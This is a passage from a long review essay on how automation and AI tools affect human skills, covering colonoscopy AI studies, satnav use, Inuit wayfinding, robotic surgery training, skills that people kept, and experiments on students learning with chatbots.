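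Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without it, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. That is closer to complacency than to skill decay, and it should be easier to reverse. An earlier experiment also found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI system marked growths for them.

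In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other tasks, such as viewing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need without AI. But patients still need doctors who look for growths when the system is off. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

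*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Norwegian trial that did not find a lasting decline. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after AI was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

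| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting level. But the trial could have missed a real decline. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and the trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it left out the smallest growths.

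Pedersen and colleagues, who include Mori from the Polish study, note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors get used to working alone again. That would fit the complacency explanation, but nobody has yet followed the same doctors both during AI use and after it stopped.

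Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single centre. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, calls the result reassuring and reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without the system. But the study team included the system's developers, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Together, the colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about how doctors perform on days when AI is off, but little evidence so far that they lose the underlying skill.

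### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Satnavs are weaker evidence that technology destroys skills than people often claim. Lenharo (2026) says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that they have eroded people's navigation skills, but few studies have followed the same people over time. In one that did, published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, then at McGill University, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Drivers who had used satnavs more during their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way.

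Dahmani and Bohbot found no sign that heavier users had turned to satnavs because they thought their sense of direction was poor, which is another possible explanation for this result. They also retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used satnavs more in the meantime had declined more steeply. That fits skill decay, but the sample was very small and the researchers did not randomly assign satnav use. Other differences between the drivers, such as how often they visited unfamiliar places, could have produced the same pattern.

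Someone who follows spoken directions to a new office every day may never learn the route, but a few trips without the satnav would fill that one gap in their knowledge. A decline in the general ability to build a mental map would be more serious, because it would affect the person in every new place. Studies of people failing to learn particular routes are often used to suggest this broader decline.

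### What decides the speed of loss

How well a person first learned a skill makes a large difference to how much of it they keep. Overlearning is practice that continues after someone can already do a task correctly. If a trainee takes ten attempts to get a task right, five more attempts are 50% overlearning. In one study, soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun lost less of the skill later. Arthur and colleagues found only a small effect of overlearning, but just 30 of their results included any information about it.

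The pilots in Casner's study had all learned to fly by hand before they came to depend on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for future pilots if airlines cut that early training. The warning applies even more strongly to students and junior staff who start using AI tools before they have mastered the work.

Hand-eye skills last longer than memory for procedures. A 1971 study, which Casner and colleagues set out to update, trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had barely suffered, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. American flying rules reflect this difference. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months and still fly on instruments.

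Frequent use slows the loss, and even occasional use may help. The 2025 analysis of skill retention identified chances to perform the task during the gap as one factor that may affect how quickly people lose the skill. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI. The accountants had worked in their profession throughout, but they had not been doing those tasks.

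Some skills come back quickly with practice, and others need proper retraining. Tatel cites research on tank crews whose knowledge of procedures such as operating a missile launcher declined without practice. Simple refresher exercises often did not restore it. In another study Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had qualified in it.

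Quick relearning can also hide a loss of skill from researchers, because people who get several attempts at a test improve as they go, and their average score makes the skill look better preserved than it was. Tatel therefore used the first attempt after the gap wherever possible. Later attempts are a fair measure for someone mending a bicycle at home, who loses only a few minutes to a clumsy start, but a doctor trying to restart a patient's heart needs to get it right on the first attempt.

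## How skills are passed on, kept or revived

Studies of skill decay test people who once had the skill. A group can lose a skill without anyone doing worse on such a test if its experts keep the skill until they retire and nobody replaces them.

Suppose a trade has 40 experts with 40-year careers, and each year one retires and one trainee qualifies. Then a machine takes over the jobs trainees used to learn on, and no more of them qualify. Ten years later the trade has 30 experts, all as good as ever, and after 40 years it has none. If one trainee in five still finds a way to learn, the trade shrinks to eight people and stays there. A before-and-after study of the experts, like the Polish one on colonoscopy, would miss this decline because the remaining experts are as skilled as before.

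### Finding the way in Igloolik

Inuit hunters from Igloolik, in Arctic Canada, travel over land with few landmarks and over moving sea ice, usually without maps or compasses. *Old Routes, New Trails* (Aporta, 2003) describes how they find their way. The prevailing west-north-west wind carves the snow into drifts that all point the same way, so a hunter can keep a course by them even after the wind has changed. Hunters name 16 bearings in relation to four winds, and also use tides, currents, animal movements and hundreds of place names.

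Boys learned to find their way by travelling with experienced hunters, who would ask them during a tea break or after a hunt where a particular place lay. Dog teams suited this teaching because they were slow and quiet.

Rifles let hunters work more on their own, and snowmobiles made travel too fast and loud for people to teach on the move. But snowmobile drivers still had to know the way, and the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver was the first device to work it out for them. The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley’s Mythology of Human Amplification* quotes a later article in which Aporta and his colleague Eric Higgs wrote that a navigator could now travel successfully "knowing nothing about navigation and very little about the environment".

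About 40 Igloolik hunters owned a GPS receiver in 1998, some because a manufacturer had given one away with each all-terrain vehicle, but only 20 to 30 were using theirs or learning to. In May 2000 the US government stopped deliberately distorting the satellite signal, and newer models showed a map. Soon most people in town owned a receiver or had a relative who did.

Hunters had good reasons to want a GPS receiver. In fog, even experienced hunters often stopped and waited, and walrus hunters burned a lot of expensive fuel looking for their camp. George Qulaut, a hunter, described coming home by boat in thick fog. The receiver pointed straight at Igloolik. An elder, Satuqsi, agreed about the direction but insisted on following the coast because he expected floating ice on the direct route. Qulaut concluded that the receiver's direction was correct and so was Satuqsi's advice, since the direct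 route would have left them stuck in the ice.

Another elder, Louis Alianakuluk, joined a search party in a blizzard and saw that its leader was following a receiver towards ridges of broken ice and possibly the edge of the floe. Alianakuluk took over and steered by the snowdrifts. Such a receiver shows the direction of a place but not any thin ice on the way.

Aporta found that experienced hunters mostly used GPS as a supplement, while younger hunters who knew less relied on it more. When he presented his research to Igloolik's elders in March 2001, they all admired the device but worried that it could break, that it could lead inexperienced people onto thin ice, and that younger people might never learn the old methods. According to Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, many of the residents who knew most about wayfinding were in their seventies or eighties,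 the last generation born on the land.

This failure to learn the skill probably began before GPS. People had been moving into permanent settlements in the region since 1959, and school and paid jobs had limited much of the hunting to weekends. In the mid-1990s, when the first receivers were arriving, several fatal and near-fatal incidents had already made people worry about inexperienced hunters who relied on machines. GPS then let people travel safely without the skill most of the time, which removed a strong reason to learn it. Aporta did not test hunters without their receivers, so nobody can say how much of the loss each change caused.

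The Igloolik Research Centre ran a GPS course that also taught Inuit wayfinding, hoping that young people's fascination with the receivers would lead them to the older methods. Aporta reports some renewed interest in these methods, but nobody formally evaluated the course.

### School workshop classes

Unlike the hunters, who chose to buy a receiver, American pupils had little say when schools changed what they taught. During the 1980s and 1990s many schools replaced industrial arts, which taught pupils to use workshop tools and machines, with "technology education", which covers newer technology and sometimes serves as an introduction to engineering. *Trends in Introductory Technology and Computer-Related Coursetaking*, a US Department of Education analysis, gives figures from the transcripts of public high school graduates.

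| Year of graduation | Took industrial arts | Took technology education | Took either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 14.0% | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| 1994 | 7.9% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| 1998 | 3.9% | 8.0% | 11.4% |

Industrial arts lost almost three-quarters of its pupils in 16 years, but the share of pupils taking either industrial arts or technology did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Some schools may have just renamed the class. The transcripts do not show how many did, or how many pupils in technology classes used a saw.

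Even in 1982, only one graduate in seven had taken industrial arts, so most Americans cannot have learned to mend things in high-school workshop classes. The figures do leave out job-specific courses in the trades and anything pupils learned before high school.

Two later figures cover the much wider category of career and technical education, which includes business and computing courses, so neither shows the change in workshop classes alone. K-12 Dive cites a Brookings Institution finding that the credits pupils earned in career and technical courses fell by 14% between 1990 and 2009. Advance CTE, an organisation that promotes these courses, reports that the share of graduates with any credit in them fell from 95% in 1992 to 88%.

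Some schools are now reviving hands-on classes. In Wisconsin, 32,000 high-school pupils took courses in architecture and construction in 2022–23, up 10% in a year, and 36,000 took manufacturing, up 13%, according to *Students Flock to Shop Class* from the National Association of Manufacturers, whose members want to hire these pupils. The classes are reviving partly because office jobs have become harder to find and college costs more.

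A workshop class matters most to people who would not otherwise start. In the earlier price example, a beginner had to do the job fifteen times before saving money overall. A pupil makes some of those clumsy first attempts at school, with a teacher watching. If the school drops the class, the pupil has to make them at home.

### Surgeons and the robot

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018), a study of surgical training, shows how learners can lose chances to practice even when they are in the same room as an expert. Beane spent two years observing at five hospitals and did interviews at 13 more. He compared open surgery, in which surgeons work with their hands in the patient, with robotic surgery, in which a surgeon sits at a console and steers the instruments.

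Most open operations take four hands, so a resident (a doctor training as a surgeon) has to help the senior surgeon, and gradually does the harder steps. In robotic surgery, one surgeon controls all four of the robot's arms. Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, describes a resident who leads much of an open prostate operation and six months later mostly watches a robotic one. She would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes in four hours. If she makes a mistake, the senior surgeon can take back control by tapping a screen, in front of everyone.

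Masuda (2020), in *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning*, quotes Beane's estimate that surgical residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" on the robot. If a surgeon needed 100 hours of operating to become competent, that would take 67 operations at 90 minutes of practice each, but 400 at 15 minutes each. Residents still finish with a licence to use the robot, so the licence does not show how little they have practised.

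The senior surgeons made the same kind of choice as the retiring worker who paid 6 and left the apprentice out of the calculation. A resident is slower and makes more mistakes, and the patient gains nothing from letting one practise. Beane told an audience of MIT alumni that if you ask an expert when to bring in a novice whose help has become optional, "the practical answer is likely never", according to MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill*.

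A minority of residents learned anyway by bending the rules. Some specialised in robotic technique from medical school onwards and got less general training as a result. Some rehearsed for long hours on simulators and with recordings of operations. The successful ones also found ways to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Urology residents, for example, arranged to work in departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did and so were more inclined to let them operate.

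Beane calls this "shadow learning" and does not recommend it. The methods produced narrow specialists and too few experts to meet demand. They also depended on other people not looking closely, which is a poor arrangement in surgery.

The sociologist Callen Anthony studied an investment bank where junior analysts, like the residents, lost practice. They pulled company data from software and passed it to senior partners, who did the valuations. One group ignored this division and worked on the valuations together. They were slower and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that the bank's software packages sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

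How robots affect training depends partly on whether people choose to let trainees operate them. In *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?*, an excerpt from his 2024 book, Beane describes how robots changed bomb disposal in the US military. Before the robots, an expert walked up to the device alone while the trainee waited in a truck a hundred metres away. Now they sit side by side in the truck, and the trainee drives the robot while the expert asks questions. Beane says this is one of the only jobs he has found where robots improved training.

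Observation and interviews are good evidence of how residents lost practice, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Beane has since co-founded a company that plans to measure the trade-off between productivity and skill for employers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The basic mechanism doesn't need a survey to support it, though, because when a job that took two people can be done by one, the second person gets less to do.

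### Skills people kept

Chess is a clear example of a skill that people kept after machines became better at it. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human player. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million accounts in December 2022, though many of them are idle. The best players do not seem to have got worse. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, in 1999, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. Ratings only compare players with their contemporaries, so this does not prove that Carlsen was stronger, but players now train with programs that show them their mistakes.

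People play chess mainly because they enjoy it, and titles and prizes add status at the top. Competition rules also protect the skill, because letting a computer choose the moves is cheating. Few jobs require unaided work in this way, because customers rarely mind how the work is done. Someone who wants a parcel delivered, for example, doesn't mind whether the driver used a satnav.

Enjoyment also keeps some household crafts going. The wool for a jumper can easily cost more than a ready-made one, yet Ravelry, a website for people who knit and crochet, had more than eight million members by 2019. At repair cafés, volunteers help visitors mend broken things and can see what they are doing wrong, which isn't possible with an online video. The Dutch journalist Martine Postma organised the first repair café in Amsterdam in October 2009, and by 2016 there were more than 1,000 around the world.

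An interest in creative reuse seems to explain people's willingness to repair things better than environmental concern does. Lefebvre, Lofthouse and Wilson (2017), in *Towards a circular economy*, surveyed 208 people with links to environmental groups, some of them at a festival of making and mending in Leicester. Willingness to repair electrical goods correlated with enjoying new and creative uses for things (0.46), but hardly at all with concern for the environment (0.07), though concern may have varied too little in this group for the survey to detect an effect. Money was the main consideration for half of them, and it could favour either repair or replacement. Knowing somebody who could help removed most of the obstacles. The survey did not test people's repair skills, and repair cafés reach far fewer people than drugstore valve testers did.

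Safety concerns led to the revival of celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars. It is slow and accurate only to about a mile and a half. The US Navy's training corps at civilian universities stopped teaching it in 2000, and the Naval Academy removed it in 2006, according to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015). AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* dates the end of the Academy's full class to the late 1990s, so a shorter version may have survived until 2006.

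The U.S. Naval Academy started teaching celestial navigation again in the summer of 2015. AP attributes the decision to the threat of cyber attacks, while the Navy also mentioned electrical failures and faulty satellites. The Navy then added the subject to its list of required skills for officers so that the training would continue after the people who had asked for it left. Classroom instruction lasts only three hours, though nearly 600 midshipmen a year also get some practice on summer cruises. That is enough to understand the method but probably not enough to rely on it in a storm.

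The Navy's new officers no longer had the skill of celestial navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and helped to rebuild the Navy's programme, as Defense One (2015) reported. Textbooks and sextants were also still available.

In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the agency noted that it had added manual exercises, such as recovering from a stall, to the training airlines must provide. It also asked airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, including the occasional whole departure or arrival. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

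So the training is compulsory, but everyday practice is not. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flight, but its guidance is not legally binding. The aviation safety group for the Americas issued similar advice in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024). None of these documents shows whether pilots now fly by hand more often. Few of the pilots in Casner's study ever practised without the main aids, which suggests that pilots seldom do so when no rule requires it.

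Private pilots have no airline to train them. In *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, Walsh (2026) reports that a US safety committee warned that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. About 40 such accidents happen each year in American private and other non-airline flying, and roughly half are fatal. The committee also credited technology with reducing these accidents, and did not say how many involved lost skill.

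### Lists of lost skills

A list of lost skills, such as shorthand or using a slide rule, doesn't show how often technology destroys skills. People who argue that it does usually start with such a list, which leaves out skills that survived, such as cooking, swimming, riding a bicycle and arithmetic, which schools still teach despite calculators. Suppose machines took over 100 tasks in the last century. A writer could list ten vanished skills whether 30 of the 100 had disappeared or 90.

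The exceptions have the same problem in reverse, since people cite chess because it survived. A fair count would start with a list of tasks that machines took over, chosen without regard to whether the skills survived, and then check what became of each skill. Nobody seems to have made such a count. Some skills may also have vanished so completely that no list could include them.

Whether a skill has been kept also depends on what counts as keeping it. Millions of people knit, but most people in rich countries could not make a jumper. Knitting is safe as a craft but has nearly disappeared as an ordinary household skill, so it could be classed as either kept or lost.

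### What preserved each skill

Without a fair count, the cases cannot show how often people lose skills. They can still show what made people keep them.

| Skill | Main reason people kept it or brought it back | How widely they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Enjoyment, with status for the best players | Millions of players |
| Knitting and home mending | Enjoyment, and sometimes saving money | A minority of households |
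| Celestial navigation in the US Navy | Safety, then a rule | All new officers, at a basic level |
| Manual flying | Safety, with a rule for training and advice for daily flights | Airline pilots, unevenly |
| Robotic surgery | Ambition to qualify and gain status | A minority of trainees |
| Inuit wayfinding | Daily need, and pride in Inuit knowledge | Mostly older and experienced hunters |

Enjoyment can keep a skill going without any organisation, but only among the people who enjoy it. A rule also covers people who would rather be doing something else, though they usually do no more than the minimum it requires. Ambition can produce real experts where the reward justifies the effort, but it leaves less determined trainees behind.

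If nobody enjoys a task and no rule protects it, people will keep doing it only if they need to, because it comes up often or the alternative is expensive. American car owners still change their own oil, for example. Once a cheap and reliable alternative exists, most people will probably stop. Newcomers will never start, and the skill will survive among specialists for as long as somebody pays them. Television repair roughly followed this course, and then customers stopped paying the specialists too.

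A later generation might need such a skill again, as the Navy did. The Navy found an academy that had kept teaching it, but a task that everyone found boring and nobody did for a living is much less likely to still have a teacher.

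## Students learning with AI tools

Schools spend much of their time on work that few pupils would choose to do, such as adding fractions and writing essays, and a chatbot can now do most of it in seconds. Pocket calculators caused a smaller version of this problem when they became cheap. Researchers have been testing them in classrooms since the 1970s, so they are the closest precedent for AI tools.

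### Calculators

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 reports on calculator use from kindergarten to Grade 12. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary maths lessons generally became better at pencil-and-paper work than pupils who had none, both in routine exercises and in problem solving. They also liked maths more and had more confidence in their ability. The exception was Grade 4, when children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills. Hembree published the analysis with Donald Dessart in 1986.

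Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, applied Hembree's method to 53 studies, and a journal article followed in 2003. Pupils who had learned with calculators did better than those who hadn't at both calculation and problem solving when they could use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, although calculators had not held pupils back overall. Only a test without calculators measures unaided performance, because a pupil who enters 17 × 24 into a calculator shows that they know when to multiply, which is worth knowing, but not that they can work out the answer themselves.

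A paper posted by Brookings (2016) counts more than 120 studies of calculator use and says the meta-analyses give "qualified support" for using calculators in lessons. It also cites surveys in which professors of education wanted more calculator use, teachers wanted less, and a large majority of the public wanted none for young children.

The results are reassuring about calculators, but only partly about chatbots. In these studies the pupils with calculators followed the same curriculum as everyone else, so they were still learning to do the sums by hand. A calculator also leaves much of a problem to the pupil. To work out how many 48-seat coaches a school needs to take 130 pupils on a trip, a pupil with a calculator has to see that this is a division, type it in, get 2.708 and realise that the school needs three coaches, whereas a chatbot given the question answers "three".

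The Grade 4 result suggests that a tool does more harm when pupils are still learning the step it replaces. It could also be due to chance, since a comparison of a dozen school years is likely to produce an odd result. The meta-analyses cover pupils whose schools kept teaching written arithmetic, so they don't contradict the observation that few adults can still do long division with confidence.

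### A chatbot in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reports a test of chatbots at a large high school in Turkey. It first appeared in 2024 as a preprint titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths.

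In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The classes differed only in the resources students had during practice. Some had their textbook and notes, some also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had a guided tutor built on the same model.

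The plain chatbot had instructions to help with the problem and do as the student asked. The guided tutor had instructions to ask for the student's work first, then give small hints, and never give the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer to each problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

| Group | Average practice score, out of 100 | Average exam score, out of 100 |
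|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only the textbook. Because exam scores were low, that 17% was a gap of 5.4 marks out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 10 marks.

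In the preprint, Bastani and colleagues also conclude that the plain chatbot did harm because most students were copying its answers. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and they missed simple arithmetic mistakes that they could have spotted if they had been following the working. When the researchers asked the chatbot the same question ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes don't seem to have caused the harm, though, because there was no clear sign that students did especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. A newer model would make far fewer mistakes, which would raise practice scores further, but it would probably do little for exam scores.

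The practice scores counted towards students' grades, so copying was a sensible way to earn marks that day. It also kept students with the plain chatbot from noticing that they had learned less than the others. Students with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, though their scores were almost the same as those of students who had only a textbook.

The guided tutor therefore prevented the harm without adding any measurable learning, even though practice scores more than doubled. Students also used it under supervision, with a teacher and another staff member making sure they didn't open other websites. A student at home who gets a hint instead of an answer can open a plain chatbot in another tab.

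This is a strong experiment because researchers decided which classes got which tool. The school already places students in ordinary classes at random, and the main analysis left out the honours classes, where placement isn't random. But the experiment covers one school and one subject, and the students took each exam minutes after practising. It shows that students learned less from a practice period, which is non-acquisition on a small scale rather than the loss of a skill they already had.

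### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked whether people try less hard after using AI. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, everyone got 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some people had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The experimenters then took the AI away without warning.

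People who had used AI got 57% of the last three problems right and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for wrong answers or bonus for right ones, so Liu and colleagues treat a skipped problem as a sign of giving up.

The first experiment had a flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. To remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with an AI tool could pass that test. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, so the AI group kept the weakest people while the other group lost them.

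The second experiment fixed this with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipped questions (10% against 7%) could have been chance. The third experiment used reading questions from practice tests for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the other group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

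The three experiments provide fairly good evidence that people do worse right after losing AI, and weaker evidence that they give up sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that people used to getting answers in seconds start to feel that two minutes on a fraction is too long. That is plausible, and it would also make it more tempting to hand the next task to AI. But participants paid a flat fee had just lost a convenient tool without warning, and some may have given up because they were annoyed.

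Ten minutes with a chatbot cannot have made adults forget fractions. The people who worked alone had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many of those with AI had not.

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Correct answers without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
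| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

This doesn't prove that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints doesn't, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 who ignored it scored 12 points higher than the people who never had it. An unused sidebar is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Similarly, some of those who asked for answers were probably weaker from the start, although the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems beforehand.

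### Price, feedback and full answers

Researchers can get round this problem by changing the conditions under which people ask for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an August 2026 experiment that did this with 704 British adults, who also worked on fractions. They practised on ten problems and then did six alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only if they explicitly asked for one.

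One group had no AI, and another had only the assistant. A third had the assistant and also got feedback after every problem from a language model, which read the person's chat and wrote a few lines on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to watch for next. A fourth group earned points for effort. A correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The last group got both the feedback and the points.

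| Group | Share of practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Share of test problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and effort points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and effort points | 10% | 64% |

Having the assistant did not significantly lower test scores, though the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss like the one Liu and colleagues found. This may be partly because the assistant tended not to give answers unless asked. Fewer than 40% of the people in the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer.

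Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of getting a test problem right by about half. People with feedback got about 66% of the test right, compared with about 60% for people without it. Both results only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they do so because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance and tested only for that. Even with feedback, people did only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

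The points scheme made people use the assistant less often, but they cut back on guidance as well as answers. It did not significantly reduce requests for full answers, and it did not improve test scores.

A pure least-effort account does not easily explain this result. If people simply take the easiest route, penalising that route should discourage them, and describing their own behaviour to them should make no difference. The opposite happened in the experiment. People who got feedback also reported less mental effort than people on the points scheme, so they were not simply putting up with more effort.

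One possible reason is that the points were worth nothing. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used real money, though very little. The study gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Those with help could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object. The button stood in for an AI that was always right.

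A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents during the middle phase. Each request for help cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points (1.5 or 2.7 cents). People charged the lower price asked for help 6.67 times on average, compared with 3.33 times for those charged the higher price.

People tended to get faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, Wu and colleagues found that the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without help, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order fits the idea that help replaces practice, but a gap as large as the one between cheap help and no help would turn up by chance about one time in ten, even in a one-sided test. The gap in the number of requests is about as uncertain. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle,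 compared with 92 for people who had never had help.

A difference of little more than a cent probably changed how often people asked. This fits the earlier board-game experiment, in which one or ten cents was enough to offset the effort of switching goals, and suggests that prices matter when they are real.

The feedback result needs a further explanation, because feedback changed neither the price nor the effort of asking. A full answer saves effort now but takes away practice, which lowers people's scores on the later test. They may have overlooked this until they got the feedback. If so, part of the problem with AI tools is ignorance, which is easier to treat than the temptation in Fudenberg and Levine's model.

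People who received the feedback were no better at predicting their own test scores, which is evidence against the idea that it gave them a clearer view of what they could do. The feedback may instead have broken a habit. Without it, people who requested a full answer on one problem requested another on the next 70% of the time, compared with 56% with feedback. Learned deference seems able to start within ten minutes, and an interruption can weaken it. Alternatively, people may have disliked repeatedly reading that the assistant had done most of their work.

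People with less confidence in their ability asked for full answers far more often. This matches the invented price example, in which beginners had the most reason to hand the task over. The learners who most need practice are therefore the most likely to skip it. But the 558 people who had the assistant chose how much help to ask for, so low confidence may reflect weak fraction skills, and the full answers may have done little extra harm.

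Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people used help. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of times they asked did not predict their improvement. This is again a correlation, because the study did not assign anyone to think first. It does suggest an easy rule for students, which is to try the problem before asking for help.

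### Where AI tools helped

AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates in supervised sessions studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay about it. Some, chosen at random, could use ordinary AI tools. All the students then took tests without AI, once straight away and once a week later.

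Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test than students who had worked without it, which would put the average AI user above about 61% of the other group. The advantage remained a week later. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but a week later, when everyone wrote unaided, their essays were better in style and relevance.

This result is compatible with the one from Turkey because the AI replaced a different part of the work. In Turkey, the chatbot solved the kind of problem that students were supposed to learn to solve. The undergraduates were supposed to learn about a topic, and the AI tools took over some of the drafting. They spent the time they saved reading and searching for information, and they reported enjoying the work more. Cognitive offloading can help when people offload something other than what they are trying to learn.

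Students who used AI to explain ideas improved more on the later essay than students who used it to write text. The second group's essays improved at first, but the improvement disappeared once they no longer had AI. Contractor and Reyes controlled which students had AI but not how they used it, so the overall gain was caused by access to AI, but the difference between the two groups may not be caused by how they used it.

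Other experiments have found that students learn less when AI gathers information for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, cites two. In one, students researched a question with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT group reported putting about 35% less effort into understanding the material than the search group, and their work was worse. In the other, people who read summaries written by a language model learned less deeply than people who had searched for themselves. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study may have avoided this because they kept reading.

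Hints are a safer form of help than answers. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints, in algebra or statistics. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with none. The two kinds of hint did not differ significantly, but the title's claim of equivalence slightly overstates this result, because a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed with 274 people spread over three conditions and four subjects. In a 2025 randomised trial, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that an AI tutor designed around good teaching practice beat a class taught by active learning, in which students solve problems together instead of listening to a lecture.

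What the tool does for the student seems to matter more than whether it is AI. The same is true of older devices. Yao cites two large randomised trials in Chinese classrooms in which smartphones lowered students' results when used without structure and raised them when teachers guided their use.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between short and long periods of AI use, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. This suggests that better models alone won't settle how AI use affects learning. But these subgroup comparisons often miss real differences, so the result is weak evidence that length of use makes no difference.

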